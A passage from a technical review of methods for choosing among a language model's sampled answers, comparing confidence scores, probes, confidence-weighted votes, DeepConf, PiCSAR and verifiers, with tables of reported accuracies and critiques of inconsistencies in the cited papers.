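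Taubenfeld and colleagues also examined how the text of low-confidence attempts differs. Two doctoral students read 90 attempts without knowing the model's confidence or the right answers, and noted any reasoning that made them doubt the result. They found such flaws in 67% of the attempts with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. In low-confidence attempts, the model was much more likely to reach a result that was not among the options and pick an option anyway (38% against 13%), or to leave out a necessary calculation (22% against 2%). It was not more likely to waver between several candidate answers.

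This is good evidence that confidence can reflect the quality of a particular attempt and not just the difficulty of the problem. It also weakens the case for giving the score to a verifier, because the students found these flaws by reading. A competent verifier might find them the same way, and the score would then add little information.

### A well-calibrated probe that selects no better than a vote

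A probe shows the sharpest contrast between calibration and selection among the signals with published within-problem figures. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether an answer would be right, using the solver's internal activations just before it wrote the answer. They tested it on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with 10 attempts per question, using Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B as solvers.

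The probe was far better calibrated than the solver's own stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a dataset it had not seen in training, its calibration error for Qwen was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was also high when attempts at different problems were pooled, but most of that advantage disappeared when only attempts at the same problem were compared.

| Dataset, Qwen3-14B | Probe, pooled | Probe, within problems | Answer frequency, within problems | Stated confidence, within problems |
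|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |

Across all four datasets, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Answer frequency, the share of attempts that give the same answer, is the information a majority vote uses. Its AUROC was 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral, so the probe was no better overall than counting answers. Stated confidence was weaker, at 0.596 and 0.544.

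Selection followed the same pattern. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per question and returned the one with the highest probe score. With Qwen, this method answered 77.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote and 87.9% for an oracle. On NQ-open, accuracy was 45.8% with the probe, 49.2% with the vote and 69.5% with the oracle. The vote beat the probe in five of the eight comparisons across both models and all four datasets. They conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer.

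The same probe can also fail in the opposite way. On MATH-500, where Qwen was right 94% of the time, the probe's calibration error rose to 0.398, but its pooled AUROC was still 0.864. A simple rescaling could fix much of that calibration error, but it couldn't fix poor discrimination because it doesn't change the order of the attempts.

Training a solver to be well calibrated may make its confidence less useful for choosing among its attempts. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models to state the probe's score as their own confidence. In one version, each attempt's training label was its own probe score. In the other, the label was the average score of all attempts at that question, so they all got the same label. The averaged labels gave better calibration. On the three datasets outside the training data, they reduced calibration error from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for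 Ministral. But a model that learned the averaged labels perfectly would state the same confidence for every attempt at a question, like the imaginary solver in the easy/hard example.

These results come from short factual questions, where an attempt often consists of recalling a name. A probe may do better in mathematics, where some attempts contain a definite error that might be detectable in the activations.

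### Closely bunched scores can still rank well

Cao and colleagues measured a spread in confidence of 0.048 within problems and 0.270 across them. The small spread within problems doesn't show how well confidence ranks attempts, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. A large spread wouldn't show this either, since scores scattered at random between 0 and 1 have a D of about 0.5.

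Taubenfeld and colleagues found that P(True) gave very similar scores to different attempts, yet it was the best of their four methods at telling right attempts from wrong ones. Earlier researchers had blamed such similar scores when confidence-weighted votes failed to beat plain ones. But the order of the scores was still informative, and stretching the differences between them before the vote made that information usable.

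With Gemma2-9B on mathematics problems, the larger the gap between two attempts' P(True) scores, the more likely the higher-scoring attempt was to be right. So a selector has more reason to trust a gap of 0.2 than one of 0.002, even if choosing by the smaller gap is still slightly better than guessing.

Results for P(True) may not apply to stated confidence, which is what Cao and colleagues hide. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so exact ties are rare. A solver that states a number tends to choose from a few round values, such as 0.85 or 0.95, so a small spread may mean that many attempts are tied, which pulls D toward 0.5. The direct measurements are better evidence that stated confidence ranks attempts poorly. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured 56.1%, and Xi and colleagues measured 0.544 and 0.596. These measurements all come from open-weight models, so they do not show how well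 Sonnet 4.6 ranks its own attempts.

### What token-probability scores respond to

A score computed from token probabilities might rank attempts by how sound their reasoning is or by how predictable their text is. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried to separate the two by breaking the links between reasoning steps while leaving each step readable. If a score depends on whether one step follows from another, breaking those links should make selection by that score worse.

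They generated 10 attempts per problem with each of three small open-weight models on five mathematics, science and logic benchmarks. They then selected the attempt with the highest score, using three scores computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the attempt. They repeated the selection under several kinds of disruption.

In the masking test, the model scores each step with the earlier steps hidden. In attempt 1 of the egg problem, it would score "13 × 2 = 26" without seeing where the 13 came from. A stricter version also hides the problem. In the shuffling test, the model scores the same steps in random order. In the small-evaluator test, Qwen2.5-0.5B computes the scores instead of the model that wrote the attempts. It has half a billion parameters, enough to detect whether a sentence looks normal but too few to follow a long argument well.

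Kim and Kim report that these disruptions lowered selection accuracy by less than 1% on average, and conclude that logical structure has little effect on the scores. Their main tables show larger losses. The figures below are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| Earlier steps masked | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
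| Earlier steps and problem masked | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Steps shuffled | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |
| Small evaluator | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Some individual drops are much larger. With the small evaluator, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, falls from 52.0% to 32.8%, although the paper's text gives this drop as 3.86 points. Masking both the problem and the earlier steps lowers Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 46.2% to 36.4%.

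The appendix conflicts with both the main tables and the text. In the appendix, the small evaluator lowers Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond only from 61.1% to 58.6% with one score, and by a point or less with the other two. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K is about 96% in the appendix but 36% in the main tables. The appendix is more believable on GSM8K, since a model that solves 96% of the harder MATH-500 problems should not fail on most grade-school ones. The average loss in the appendix across all models, benchmarks and scores is 1.2 points from shuffling and 1.6 points from the small evaluator. Both losses are modest but exceed the 1% that Kim and Kim report.

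Even a small loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores originally helped. If selecting by a score beats a random choice by two points, losing 1.6 points removes most of the benefit. On GPQA-Diamond, Kim and Kim report that Phi's attempts average 23.9% accuracy, while selecting by confidence gets 21.7% in their main table, before any disruption. If a score is no better than chance, there is no benefit for shuffling the steps to remove.

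Kim and Kim ran two further tests. In one, another model paraphrased each step, and in the other, they cut off the later part of each attempt. Neither change made much difference. But they ran both tests only with Qwen on MATH-500, where about 96% of the selected attempts were already right, so few problems can have had enough wrong attempts for the selector to matter. The largest loss from paraphrasing, 0.2 points, is one problem out of 500.

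Kim and Kim also propose a replacement score, which subtracts half of the masked score from the ordinary one to isolate the links between steps. In the text, they report a gain in average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.1%, but in the accompanying table the new score does slightly worse than the ordinary one on all five benchmarks when nothing is disrupted.

Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that token-probability scores depend partly on local fluency, but not that the scores ignore reasoning. They did not test stated confidence, so Cao and colleagues' suggestion that it follows surface features remains open.

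Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence of surface effects. In all five of their models, tokens for digits, mathematical symbols or punctuation had higher average certainty than tokens for ordinary words. When a word was split into several tokens, the later ones also scored higher than the first, presumably because the start of a word largely determines the rest. An attempt with more arithmetic or formatting can therefore get a higher average score without being more likely to be right. Giving each type of token equal weight improved within-problem discrimination in four of the five models, but only by about 0.01 to 0.02.

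How well confidence separates right from wrong attempts also depends on which part of the attempt developers score and how they score it. Scores from the opening of an attempt gave almost no information about whether it was better than others at the same problem, while scores from the end gave more. Scoring only the final answer's tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.615 for the whole attempt. For Qwen3-8B, the logit gap reached 0.674, but the log probability of the most likely token reached only 0.493, which is no better than chance. GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance with all four scores that Zhou and colleagues tried. A report on whether "token confidence" helps with selection is therefore hard to use unless it specifies the model, the score and the part of the attempt.

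### How to run the measurement

A developer needs problems with known answers, similar to those the system will face, and several attempts at each, made with the same solver, prompt and temperature that the system will use. The solver should make the same number of attempts at every problem, even when it is confident, unlike the solver in Cao and colleagues' harness.

Ten attempts per problem, as Xi and colleagues used, is a reasonable minimum, and 30 is better when the solver is strong. Only problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt provide pairs to compare. If a solver gets a problem right 90% of the time, the chance of having both right and wrong attempts is 34% with four attempts, 65% with ten and 96% with 30.

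The next step is to mark each attempt and set aside the problems that are not mixed, meaning those where all attempts are right or all are wrong. The developer should still record how many were set aside, because no selector can change the result on them. Of the 4,000 questions that Xi and colleagues put to Qwen, 1,019 were mixed. Accurate marking matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark, since one mislabeled attempt on a mixed problem affects every pair that includes it. Xi and colleagues used a language model to mark answers. In a sample of 200, a human review of the suspicious cases and a few others found one clear error.

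The measure is D, computed for each mixed problem with half credit for ties and then averaged over problems. Reporting the share of tied pairs also helps show whether a low average comes from wrong rankings or from a solver that keeps repeating the same number. Missing scores should be counted separately, because attempts without a usable confidence number may differ from the rest. On NQ-open, Qwen stated one in only 72% of its attempts.

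The uncertainty interval should come from resampling whole problems. Attempts at the same problem are related, so treating thousands of pairs as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws as many problems as the original set contains, at random with replacement, keeps all attempts at each drawn problem together and recomputes the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With 158 mixed problems, Xi and colleagues got an interval of 0.511 to 0.610 for the probe on SimpleQA. With all 1,019, it was 0.631 to 0.669. A test with 100 mixed problems would have a margin of roughly 0.06 on either side, too wide to distinguish a weak signal from none.

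The developer should also measure how well answer frequency separates right from wrong on the same attempts, since a vote needs no further sampling. Any comparison of two signals should resample the difference between them, using the same drawn problems for both. For Qwen, the probe's lead over answer frequency, 0.650 against 0.637, is smaller than the margin of error on the probe's figure alone. If the developer tries many scores, prompts or token ranges and keeps the best, the final figure should come from problems that weren't used to choose it.

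## Select by confidence: weighted votes and filters

If confidence ranks right attempts above wrong ones slightly more often than chance, a formula can use it to improve on a majority vote. No model has to read the attempts, so this adds little compute. A designer who hides the solver's confidence from the verifier could still use it in the formula.

### The weighted vote and its temperature

A confidence-weighted vote gives each attempt a weight, adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The simplest weight is the confidence score itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues use a softmax instead, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. An attempt with confidence *cᵢ* gets the weight

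wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all attempts at the problem. *T* is a temperature, separate from the one used in sampling, and it controls how much a difference in confidence matters. An attempt whose confidence is higher by *T* weighs about 2.7 times as much. At a very high temperature, all attempts weigh the same and the result is a plain majority vote. As the temperature approaches zero, the most confident attempt takes all the weight, however many attempts disagree with it.

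Suppose the solver makes five new attempts at the egg problem. Three reach the wrong answer, $26, with confidences of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20. Two reach the right answer, $18, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85.

| Temperature | Weight behind $26 | Weight behind $18 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (plain vote) | 60% | 40% | $26 |
| 1 | 52% | 48% | $26 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 57% | $18 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 33% | $26 |
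| Near zero (most confident attempt) | 100% | 0% | $26 |

Both temperature limits give the wrong answer. The plain vote gives full weight to two attempts that the solver doubted, and the lowest temperatures rely on a single overconfident attempt. A temperature of 0.2 gives $18, because two confident attempts outweigh one that is only slightly more confident. Using the raw scores as weights also gives $18, by 1.75 to 1.45.

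### Gains over a plain vote

Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned one temperature for each model and confidence method on a tenth of their questions. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a plain vote over the same 10 attempts, averaged over all their models and datasets. A gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%.

| Confidence method | Raw scores as weights | Softmax, temperature 1 | Softmax, tuned |
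|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.8% | +0.8% | +1.1% |
| Probability of the attempt | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.8% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | +0.4% | −1.4% | +0.4% |

A stated confidence of 0 or 1 gained 0.2%. The gains were larger with only five attempts, at 1.6% for P(True) and 0.8% for the 0-to-100 rating. They were also larger on the MATH competition problems, where P(True) gained 2.0% with 10 attempts.

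The savings of up to 46% in the number of attempts are another measure of these same results. They look more impressive because a plain vote improves slowly after the first few attempts and may need many more to gain a single point. Collecting the score takes only about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token per attempt.

The loss for stated confidence at temperature 1 comes from its 0 to 100 scale. An attempt rated 90 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one rated 80, so the vote almost always returns the most confident attempt. P(True) ranges from 0 to 1, so at the same temperature one attempt can weigh at most about 2.7 times as much as another. A developer who copies a temperature from a system with a different scale could therefore do worse than a plain vote.

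### Stated confidence in a 16-attempt vote

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from stated confidence. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question from OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. A plain vote was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy was 75.3% when the model also described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, and these levels counted as 3, 2 and 1 votes. It was 78.3% when the weight was a confidence score from 0 to 10, perhaps because the finer scale left fewer attempts tied.

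This result favors using stated confidence, but the methods differed in more than their weights. Zhang and colleagues did not ask for confidence in the plain vote, so the three methods used different prompts and different attempts. Some of the gain could come from the model answering better when asked for its confidence. An unweighted vote on the answers from the 0-to-10 condition would have isolated the effect of the weights, but they don't report one. In their tests on other models, removing the confidence question did not change accuracy, which makes better answers a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out for gpt-4.1-nano.

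They also give no uncertainty interval and call the experiment small and illustrative. The gain of 5.2 percentage points is more than ten times what Taubenfeld and colleagues found for stated confidence with 10 attempts, so a developer shouldn't expect a similar gain elsewhere without testing.

### Deep Think with Confidence

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities to discard attempts as well as to weight them. Their method, DeepConf, first computes a confidence value for each token by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens and reversing the sign. The value is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 are then very unlikely. With two tokens instead of 20, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.7.

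Averaging this value over a long attempt could hide a short stretch in which the solver's confidence dropped. DeepConf therefore averages over sliding windows, usually of 2,048 tokens. An attempt's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then keeps the top 10% or 90% of attempts by score and takes a vote among them, weighted by score.

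The table shows results with 512 attempts per problem, scored on their last 2,048 tokens. AIME and HMMT are high-school mathematics competitions.

| Solver and competition | Plain vote | Weighted, all attempts | Weighted, top 90% | Weighted, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.4% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
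| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 75.7% |
| Average of 23 solver–dataset pairs | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |

Weighting votes by confidence barely changes DeepConf's accuracy on its own. DeepConf has no temperature to widen the differences between scores, so most attempts count nearly equally. Discarding the least confident 90% of attempts produces nearly all of the gain and also causes the losses. When each attempt was scored by its least confident window, the top-10% filter beat the plain vote in 12 of 20 settings and lost in eight, with an average gain of 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident attempts share a wrong answer.

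Each of these competitions has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-8B's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about one and a half problems, and Qwen3-8B's loss to about two. Fu and colleagues averaged each figure over 64 runs, but every run drew from the same pool of attempts at the same problems. Averaging therefore reduces random variation from sampling but doesn't show how the method would do on other problems. The 99.9% is also the highest result from the many scores and filters they tried on that competition.

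DeepConf can also save computation by stopping weak attempts early. It first completes 16 attempts and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then stops any later attempt as soon as the confidence of one window falls below that threshold. If an attempt's score is its lowest window confidence, later text can't raise it, so the filter would have discarded the attempt anyway. DeepConf stops sampling altogether once one answer has 95% of the weight.

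With the threshold set for the top 10%, this used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a full 512-attempt vote for three of the solvers on four competitions. GPT-OSS-120B used 85% fewer on AIME 2025 and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote. The largest drop in accuracy was 4.4 points, for Qwen3-8B on the same competition.

Much of the token saving doesn't depend on confidence. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping individual attempts saved 30% of the tokens, and adding the 95% rule raised this to 67%. With the milder top-90% threshold, the savings were 3% and 56%. A plain vote could also stop once most attempts agree, so the full 512-attempt vote is an easy baseline to beat on token use.

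### Scoring the reasoning and the answer together

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, skip the vote and return the single attempt with the highest score. For a problem *x*, reasoning *r* and answer *y*, the score is

log p(r | x) + log p(y | r, x)

The first term is the log probability of the reasoning text, summed over its tokens. The second measures how probable the answer is given that reasoning. To compute it, PiCSAR follows the reasoning with an instruction to state the final answer, then measures the probability the model gives to the answer already in the attempt.

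The first term strongly favors short attempts. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the term is −10.5 for 100 tokens of reasoning and −21.1 for 200. Lowering the answer's probability from 1 to 0.1 lowers the score by only 2.3, so the choice would depend on the difference in length. A variant, PiCSAR-N, divides the first term by the number of tokens. The first term is then the same for both attempts, and the choice depends on the answer's probability.

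With six attempts per problem, PiCSAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 46.3% with a plain vote to 53.3%. On AIME 2025, it raised a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 38.3% to 51.1%. The stronger Qwen3-32B gained one point on MATH-500 with six attempts, and with 16 the plain vote scored slightly higher.

The largest gains are over weak votes. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% on MATH-500 with a single attempt that always took the most likely token, which was better than its six-attempt vote. The small Qwen model's vote was also below the average accuracy of its single attempts, 41.3%. When sampling is noisy, choosing the most probable text may mostly undo the noise.

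Leang and colleagues' headline gain of 10.18 points on MATH-500 is doubtful. It comes from PiCSAR-N with Llama-3.1-70B. In that row of their results, four of the eight accuracies and all eight standard errors match those in the Qwen3-8B row exactly, which suggests a copying error.

A different, smaller model can supply the answer term with little loss of accuracy, which helps when the solver's own probabilities are unavailable for that step. But Leang and colleagues found that the scores are not comparable between models, so a formula should not rank different solvers' attempts by their raw scores.

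### Why the most confident attempt is a risky choice

PiCSAR's results are unusual for a method that picks one attempt. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that returning the attempt with the highest P(True) was 1.9% less accurate than a plain vote with five attempts, and 4.5% less accurate with ten. The most confident of ten attempts was as accurate as a plain vote over about five. Using confidence only to break ties raised accuracy by 0.7% with ten attempts.

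Picking the top-scoring attempt gets riskier with more attempts, because a right attempt has to outscore every wrong one. If each wrong attempt has a 1% chance of scoring above every right one, the chance that at least one does rises from about 10% with ten wrong attempts to 63% with 100. In a weighted vote, a wrong attempt with an unusually high score adds weight only to its own answer, and several right attempts can outweigh it.

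Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, compared the two rules with 128 attempts per problem. Their score comes from a small module added to the solver. A special token activates the module, which reads the solver's stored internal states and outputs a number from 0 to 1. They trained the module on attempts marked right or wrong, so the score is a learned estimate of correctness, closer to a probe than to anything the solver states. They also tested DeepConf's score, which needs no training. For the weighted votes, they first discarded the lower-scoring half of the attempts.

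| Solver and competition | Average attempt | Plain vote | DeepConf, weighted vote | DeepConf, top attempt | One-token, weighted vote | One-token, top attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 60.3% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 65.0% | 83.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 43.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 51.8% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 53.9% | 70.8% | 63.2% |
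| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 44.8% | 38.9% | 49.6% | 47.1% |

The weighted vote won every time. Even with the trained score, the top attempt was less accurate than a plain vote in three of the four settings. With DeepConf's score, the top attempt was at most five points better than a random one, and on one competition it was worse. So the problem with picking the top attempt is not limited to crude confidence signals. The trained score's success as a weight is weaker evidence about stated confidence, because that score was trained on thousands of marked attempts and the solver's own ratings were not.

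### Replications and failures in 2026

DeepConf has kept its advantage over plain voting in some later tests, but the advantage is small. It beat a plain vote by between 0.05 and 3.4 points in all six settings that Zhuang and colleagues tried, including two with Qwen3-8B. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied it to software agents that do tasks on websites, with 10 candidates. The best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

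*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) concludes that DeepConf's lowest-window score largely measures how long an attempt is. A longer attempt has more windows, so its lowest score tends to be lower even if the solver is no less certain on average. Length already predicts correctness, because solvers often write more when they are struggling. A developer could therefore get some of the same benefit by preferring shorter attempts, without access to token probabilities. Length may also explain some of PiCSAR's success. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attempts it ranked highest averaged 16 sentences, while those it ranked lowest averaged 65.

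*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the broadest negative result. None of its 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain was therefore at most about 0.8 points, and it could be as low as 0.2 if the plain vote was right whenever the weighted vote was wrong.

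This result is consistent with the gains of about 1% that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured on thousands of questions per dataset. A gain that small is hard to detect in any one combination, especially after correcting for 280 tests. Both results suggest that a developer shouldn't expect much from weighting alone.

Althoubi also suggests why weighting may help less with reasoning models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match when it reasoned at length than when it answered directly, so the weights have to overcome more votes for the same mistake. Reasoning can also reverse the meaning of a confidence score. A higher log probability for an answer predicted that it was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on.

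*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most hard science problems. Its first version stated that confidence on these problems does not indicate correctness. A later version withdrew that claim as false when comparing different questions, though it may still hold when comparing attempts at the same question.

A developer who wants to use a confidence formula should therefore compare it with a plain vote and with a vote that favors shorter attempts, on problems that were not used to tune the formula's temperature and filter.

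## Select by verifier: when reading the attempts beats counting or confidence

Votes and confidence formulas both tend to fail when most attempts share a mistake. A verifier that reads the reasoning can find that mistake, even if only one attempt avoids it. But it can also reject a correct answer that most attempts reached, so it has to be reliable enough to justify overriding the vote.

### When a verdict should overturn a vote

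The rule for overturning a vote compares the strength of the verdict with the strength of the vote. Agrawal and colleagues first estimated how often an answer with a given number of votes is right, from four attempts at each problem in part of GSM8K. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Votes out of four | Chance of being right | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 0.11 |
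| 2 | 51.1% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 3.50 |

Suppose the vote is 3 to 1, and the verifier approves the less popular answer, the challenger. The likelihood ratio of this verdict, Λ, is the verifier's approval rate for right answers divided by its approval rate for wrong ones. The challenger's updated odds exceed the majority answer's odds when

Λ > (odds of the majority answer) / (odds of the challenger)

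This threshold is 32.4 before rounding for a 3–1 vote and 9.7 for a 2–1–1 vote. For a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be. Take 1,000 problems with a 3–1 vote, where the majority answer is right on 778, the challenger on 97 and neither on 125. A verifier that approves 80% of right challengers and 8% of wrong ones has a ratio of 10, far below what the rule requires. Yet switching to the challenger whenever the verifier approves it would gain about 78 problems where the challenger is right and lose about 62 where the majority is right.

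The rule misses this because it updates the challenger's odds but leaves the majority's unchanged. At most one of the two answers can be right, so evidence for the challenger is also evidence against the majority. If the verifier is equally likely to approve a wrong challenger whether or not the majority is right, the break-even likelihood ratio is 77.8 / 9.7, or about 8. For a 2–1–1 vote it is about 5. Weak evidence, such as a high stated confidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, still falls short of these lower thresholds.

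### A stronger verifier gains and the solver loses

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule with three small solvers of 4 to 12 billion parameters. All three made four attempts at each GSM8K problem, and two of them did the same on MATH-500 and JEEBench. Each set also included altered versions of its problems, and in about half of these, the method that worked on the original gives a wrong answer.

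If all four attempts agreed, the system returned their answer without calling a verifier. Otherwise, it showed the verifier one solution for each distinct answer in a single call. For each solution, the verifier had to quote the facts it relied on, mark whether it used them correctly, check the conditions its method required and declare it sound or flawed. The system then used a fixed rule to choose the answer. It returned the solution the verifier had declared sound, or the one with the most votes if there were several. If there were none, it returned the majority answer.

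They ran this procedure twice on the same attempts, with the same prompt and rule. In one run, each solver checked its own work. In the other, the verifier was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoning model. They also gave GPT-OSS-120B a simpler prompt, which let it reason freely and then name one solution or none.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
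| Solver checks itself, structured form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, structured form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Oracle accuracy | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

With the structured form, the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points over the vote. The solver checking itself lost 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, though the 2.2-point loss could be chance. The likelihood ratios explain the difference. On GSM8K, the solvers approved 57% of right solutions and 37% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. GPT-OSS-120B approved 87% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5. On the other two benchmarks, the solvers' ratios were 1.3 and 1.1, too low to justify overturning any vote except a tie.

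The solvers often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one altered problem, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The solver quoted that condition correctly, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. In 83% of 41 such checks, the solver discussed the changed condition but still approved the solution that got it wrong.

Only 27 of the stronger verifier's 169 overturned votes were 3–1 majorities. On MATH-500, the verifier's ratio was 11.8, well below the 27.9 needed to overturn a 3–1 vote under the rule. The verifier still overturned five such votes and was right each time. On GSM8K, where the ratio was also slightly below the bar, overturning 14 such votes corrected ten answers and made two correct answers wrong. These numbers are small, but they fit the argument that the bar is too high. Agrawal and colleagues offer another explanation: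 the verifier usually also declares the majority's solution flawed, which adds to the evidence against it.

Free-form judging beat the structured form by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. The structured form made the verifier too reluctant to approve solutions to hard problems. On JEEBench, it approved only 25% of the right solutions, so the majority answer usually stood. The free-form judge also often declined to choose, but when it named a solution on JEEBench, it was right 98% of the time. It corrected 98 of the majority vote's errors there and replaced no right answers with wrong ones. The GSM8K difference rests on only seven cases, but the other two differences are well supported.

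GPT-OSS-120B helped vet the altered problems, and Agrawal and colleagues kept only those it could solve, which could have favored it as a verifier. This is probably not the main explanation for the gains, because on the original problems the structured form also beat the vote by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points, and free-form judging beat it by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2.

The experiment doesn't show whether hiding the vote counts helped, because both prompts withheld them and no run gave the same verifier the same solutions with the counts included. There is some sign that a weak verifier does better with them. Universal Self-Consistency has the solver read all four attempts, including repeated answers, and pick the most consistent one. It did about as well as the vote on GSM8K and MATH-500, while the solver did worse when it checked its own attempts without the counts. Following the majority may protect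 a weak verifier from its own misjudgments, but the prompts for these two methods also differ in other ways.

The verifier didn't see the solver's confidence in any run either. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well GPT-OSS-120B solves the original problems alone. If it does better alone than as a verifier, a designer who can run it may not need the small solver's attempts. GPT-OSS-120B also differs from the solvers in size, model family and training, so the experiment can't show which of these makes it a better verifier.

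A strong solver leaves less for any verifier to fix. With solvers of 24 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, the vote's accuracy was 96.9% and oracle accuracy was 99.0%.

### Verifiers and confidence on the same attempts

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) compares confidence with an inverse model used as a verifier on the same attempts. An ordinary solver takes a problem and produces reasoning, then an answer. The inverse model takes the problem and the answer, and predicts the reasoning. An attempt scores high if its reasoning is what the inverse model would predict for that problem and answer.

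The score is the average log probability that the inverse model assigns to the tokens of the reasoning. This resembles the solver's own token-probability score, but Korman trained the inverse model on right and wrong attempts at the same problems. The training applied a penalty unless the reasoning from right attempts scored higher by a set margin. Without this penalty, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer.

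The solver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that Korman had already trained on both tasks, GSM8K and Countdown. In Countdown, the solver must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The table shows accuracy with 32 attempts per problem, counting only problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
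| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Solver's token probabilities | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random attempt | 56.1% | 63.8% |

The verifier beat confidence on both tasks. On GSM8K, choosing by the solver's token probabilities was no better than choosing at random. But the verifier's lead over the vote there was only about five problems out of 472, which could be due to chance.

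The near-tie comes from two large differences that almost cancel. On the 141 GSM8K problems where right attempts were in the minority, the inverse model was right 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. On the other 331, the inverse model was right 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%. Compared with the vote, the inverse model therefore gained about 27 problems in the first group and lost about 23 in the second. A rule that used the vote's answer when the majority was strong might have kept more of the gain.

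The Countdown result is impressive but less useful in practice, because a real system wouldn't need a trained verifier. A few lines of code can check whether an expression uses the given numbers and reaches the target. The vote may also be at a disadvantage, since two correct attempts can give different expressions. Korman suggests that the inverse model does better on Countdown because the answer reveals much of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number.

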